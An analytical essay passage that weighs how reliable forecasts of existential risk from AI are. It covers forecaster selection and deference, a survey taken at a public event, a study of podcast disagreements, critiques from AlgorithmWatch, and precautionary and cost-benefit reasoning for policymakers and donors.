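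Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar cases nor a well-understood physical process from which to estimate its probability. Insurers have a reference class of similar drivers whose past accidents they can count. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Some forecasters compare AI catastrophe with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly industrial accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has already caused would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's technology.

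Forecasters must then rely on their own judgment, and they disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of 12% or more, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found the same kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

A good record on other questions may not show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks can be trusted, because someone who greatly exaggerates those risks could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives any event less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring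 rule, and about a trillion under another.

This overstates the difficulty, because it assumes that the two people forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule. Far fewer would be needed to detect exaggeration of the kind that matters here. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. The harder problem is that accuracy about other unlikely events, such as coups and earthquakes, is weak evidence of accuracy about superintelligence.

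Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who want to ban the release of open AI models need a justification they can explain to the people who would lose by it. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A donor who gives $100 to AI safety restricts nobody's freedom, so this part of their argument does not apply to her. She still has to decide whether to trust the forecasts, though, so the lack of evidence for them matters to her too.

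As Grace argued in defence of her surveys, a government that refuses to give a number still acts on an unstated guess. One reader of the essay pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of judgment themselves when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

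Another reader raised a more serious problem for donors, which is that a probability of doom does not show how much a particular policy would reduce it. For an asteroid, astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then the chance of deflecting it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. It is therefore hard even to define the share of the risk that extra work removes, which was the least certain of the four factors.

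### Forecasts that failed

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, question an earlier step in the case, the belief that AGI is coming and will transform society. They trace this belief to a long tradition of extrapolating from trends. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction that technological progress would be rising in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Later writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did the same with computer chips.

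Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth in most technologies levels off. In 2005, he fitted a curve to internet use and predicted that use would level off at about 72%. In the United States it is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who believes AGI is coming has to defend several claims that science cannot yet settle: that machines can become intelligent in a way people can recognise, that history will keep following its long-run patterns, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find.

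Their argument is strong against anyone who calls AGI inevitable, but weaker against someone who gives it a 25% chance of arriving within ten years, because that estimate doesn't require certainty about any of the three claims. A forecast for the next decade also relies less on the overall course of history than Adams's did, since it can start from direct measurements of AI systems.

The most common reply is that recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Forecasters on several panels expected slower progress than actually occurred. But this error is widely known, and forecasters may since have corrected or overcorrected for it, so it does not show that today's forecasts are also too cautious.

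Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times point out that predicted disasters from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug did not happen, and say this was because people fixed the problems as they appeared. If so, the warnings may have been useful, and some were wrong only because people acted on them.

In an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander describes a doctor who warns a patient against an experimental drug. The patient takes it and is fine. Anyone who warns early enough about a danger that arrives at an unknown point will be wrong at first, and people may have stopped listening by the time it comes.

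An example with invented numbers shows how much a false alarm should count. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose. Otherwise, it becomes deadly at one of ten increasing doses, each equally likely, so the first dose carries a 5% risk. After five safe doses, the chance that the drug is deadly at some dose has fallen from 50% to 33%. But that 33% is now spread over only five remaining doses, so the risk from the sixth is about 7%. The patient should therefore trust the doctor's theory less, but not feel safer about the next dose. The same reasoning applies to AI only if each new generation of models resembles a larger dose, which is plausible for systems that keep getting more capable.

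The belief that AGI is coming can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will do almost anything to build it first. Coxon similarly said that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Confidently predicting that AGI is five years away might therefore make it arrive sooner, even if the prediction is meant as a warning.

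Warnings can also slow AI development. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. An extrapolated date is an estimate of when AGI might arrive if people let the trend continue, which is partly a political choice.

### Who makes the estimates

People who study existential risk from AI have mostly chosen to do so because it worried them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and then work among others who think so too. They suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community, and they see a large overlap between forecasters and effective altruists. The selection of survey respondents raises the same concern, but data on who replied can partly correct for that, while it is harder to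 correct for who chose the profession.

Selection can also push estimates down. People who are convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to work at an AI company or leave one, as Coxon did. Those who stay have careers, and often shares, that depend on the technology. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff may know more, or they may have joined Anthropic early because they were already worried. Some cynics think that people at the largest companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would keep out competitors, but this hardly explains why a researcher would resign and call for a halt.

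Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, though he gave no number. This is only one person's view, but it is better evidence than a long-held fear would be, because his earlier optimism makes it harder to attribute to habitual pessimism.

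Deference makes a small amount of evidence look like a lot. Hinton was endorsing a figure Hubinger had just made public, so the two estimates do not count as separate findings. In the earlier interview, Hinton remarked that his estimate of 10% to 20% agreed with Musk's. If a hundred people have read the same few books and talk to one another, and their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as that of two independent people. The strength of the correlation among people who worry about AI is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to grow, since forecasters can now start from published medians and adjust them slightly. Estimates might then converge without any new evidence.

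An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much opinions depend on who is present. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The two men surveyed the audience before and after, and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

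| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Very or completely confident in their answer | 17% | 28% |
| Agreed that the risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Much of the difference must come from the audience, who had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Respondents to the Harvard survey were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges instead of writing in their own figure. Only one of the seven was below 5%. The calculations counted the range labelled "possible but unlikely" as 30%.

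The event's effect depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. This group also gained the most confidence. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The two groups had given similar answers before the event.

Changing one's mind after hearing a new argument can be reasonable, but nobody learned anything that evening about how a superintelligence would behave. Kestin and Soares did not run a comparison event with a sceptical speaker, and an hour with Thorstad might have moved the newcomers just as far the other way. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Only ten people described themselves as experts, so their reaction is weak evidence. The results do suggest that a newcomer's estimate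 can depend on which case they heard first, and that people can gain confidence faster than they gain knowledge.

### What the two sides disagree about

Better forecasts would do little to settle the dispute if it were mostly about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of the disagreement in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did this independently, and a third combined their results.

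The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs, and in 7,526 of them the two conclusions contradicted each other. The models then looked for each pair's root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
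|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the remaining disagreements are about definitions. The guests often discussed present facts but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and describe current AI in similar ways. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether other AI systems could contain a failure. Ten of the optimistic guests relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, so timelines are one of several parts of the dispute.

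The method has obvious weaknesses. The 7,526 pairs come from fewer than two hundred conclusions, so they are far from independent. Most of the speakers never debated each other, and some contradictions might have disappeared if they had. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample of people with opinions about AI. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, which is reassuring about the extraction but weaker evidence that the models' later judgments were sound. Still, Koçak and colleagues used an entirely different method from the Forecasting Research Institute, which had opponents argue for eight weeks, and reached much the same conclusion.

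If they are right, more facts about today's models will not end the argument quickly, because both sides can accept those facts and still disagree. Evidence about causes would help, such as experiments on whether training changes a model's goals or only hides them. But the podcast guests were arguing about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Whether preventing one should take priority over preventing malaria depends much more on values, starting with how much future people count.

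### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, thinks talk of superintelligence draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to how longtermists reason about them.

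They argue that expected-value calculations look neutral but favour whatever is easiest to count. It is easy to include trillions of future lives in a calculation, but hard to include dignity, justice or a worker's rights. Even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost endless future, then outweighs every present concern. They also suspect that longtermists overlook dangers with complicated causes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, for instance, and leave countries unable to cooperate against any threat to their survival. Finally, a focus on distant catastrophe suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for what their products do now.

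Much of this applies only to versions of the case that count future generations. Someone who fears for people alive today can make the case without appealing to trillions of future lives. Concern for rights can also support action on extinction. A person can object that companies are endangering his life without his consent, and this objection doesn't depend on multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake.

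The claim about displaced attention is factual, and Loi and colleagues support it mostly with examples of influence. They report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI alignment research, and that one of its fellowships placed a staff member with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. These examples show that the movement has money and access, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to people harmed by biased algorithms, or that the senator paid less attention to them. A proper test would compare how people rank present harms before and after reading about extinction, or track what legislators do when extinction gets heavy news coverage.

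In September 2026, in the week when Coxon's resignation made headlines, California's governor signed bills requiring more transparency from leading AI companies and setting up a register of AI auditors. State lawmakers were also advancing bills about addictive social media and the use of AI at work. Fear of extinction evidently did not stop these bills, so this does not look like displacement. But this is one state in one unusual week, and the bills may have been moving for months.

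Putting AI first at 80,000 Hours mainly displaced advice on other problems that effective altruists care about, such as global health, and not the accountability work that AlgorithmWatch defends.

### What follows from not knowing

Critics of confident forecasts sometimes make a confident forecast of their own. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an Astral Codex Ten reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Alexander summarises the "safe uncertainty fallacy" as the argument that nobody can predict anything about AI, and therefore it will be fine.

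Someone who knows nothing about the future has no reason to prefer one probability of extinction to another, because the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If the only two are that humanity keeps control or loses it, she might give each 50%. If extinction is one of a thousand different futures, she might give it 0.1%. A better version of the argument, that she should give extinction a low probability because it is one outcome among a great many, depends on using the longer list, which she has no reason to choose. People who move from "we can't rule it out" to "it is likely" make the opposite mistake.

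The philosopher Huw Price thinks we can act sensibly without settling on a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) defends the familiar safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers thought the true risk was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone.

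He directs the argument at an editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He accepts that some excellent scientists doubt the danger, but argues that anyone who wants to dismiss the risk must show that it is extremely small, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. He adds that probabilities in risk management are often vague and disputed, but that people have to use them anyway because doing nothing is also a choice. He answers the objection that his rule would let any wild threat paralyse us by saying that serious people do not put the risk from AI anywhere near as low as one in a trillion.

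Price places the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict AI. Both can be right, because they have different actions in mind. Weak evidence can justify research and monitoring without justifying a ban, just as suspicion can justify a police investigation without justifying a prison sentence.

The method that Shulman and Thornley used can estimate how high the risk of everyone dying must be to justify a policy's cost. At $7 million per life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2.3 quadrillion. In one invented example, a research programme costs $1 billion and removes a thousandth of the risk. It is worth funding if the risk is above 0.04%, which even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study would accept. In another, a pause costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk, so it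 is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.43%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is just below that threshold, while the AI experts' 3% is about seven times the threshold. A government could therefore fund the research without deciding whose estimate to believe, but it would have to decide that before it could judge the pause.

Price's rule does not rank disasters by priority. Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are all far above one in ten million, so those dangers deserve precautions too. Price acknowledges that money and time are limited, and recommends that people working on short-term and long-term risks from AI join forces. But a donor could not use his argument to decide how to divide $100 among AI safety, vaccines and bednets.

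Uncertainty may even count against the option that looks best. Suppose that bednets and AI research do equal good per dollar, and that the estimate for bednets is accurate, while the estimate for AI research is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 100. A donor who picks the higher estimate will choose AI research half the time, and each time she will overrate it a hundredfold. Similarly, a donor who compares many causes and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose one whose estimate is far too high.

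A donor should therefore discount AI risk's lead over other causes, and the discount should be larger when the estimates behind that lead are rougher. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the future population, work on AI does 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets, and still 40 times as much after a hundredfold discount. If only people alive today count, Lifland's figure of $375 per life implies that work on AI does about 15 times as much good per dollar as bednets. After the same discount, bednets do nearly seven times as much good as work on AI.
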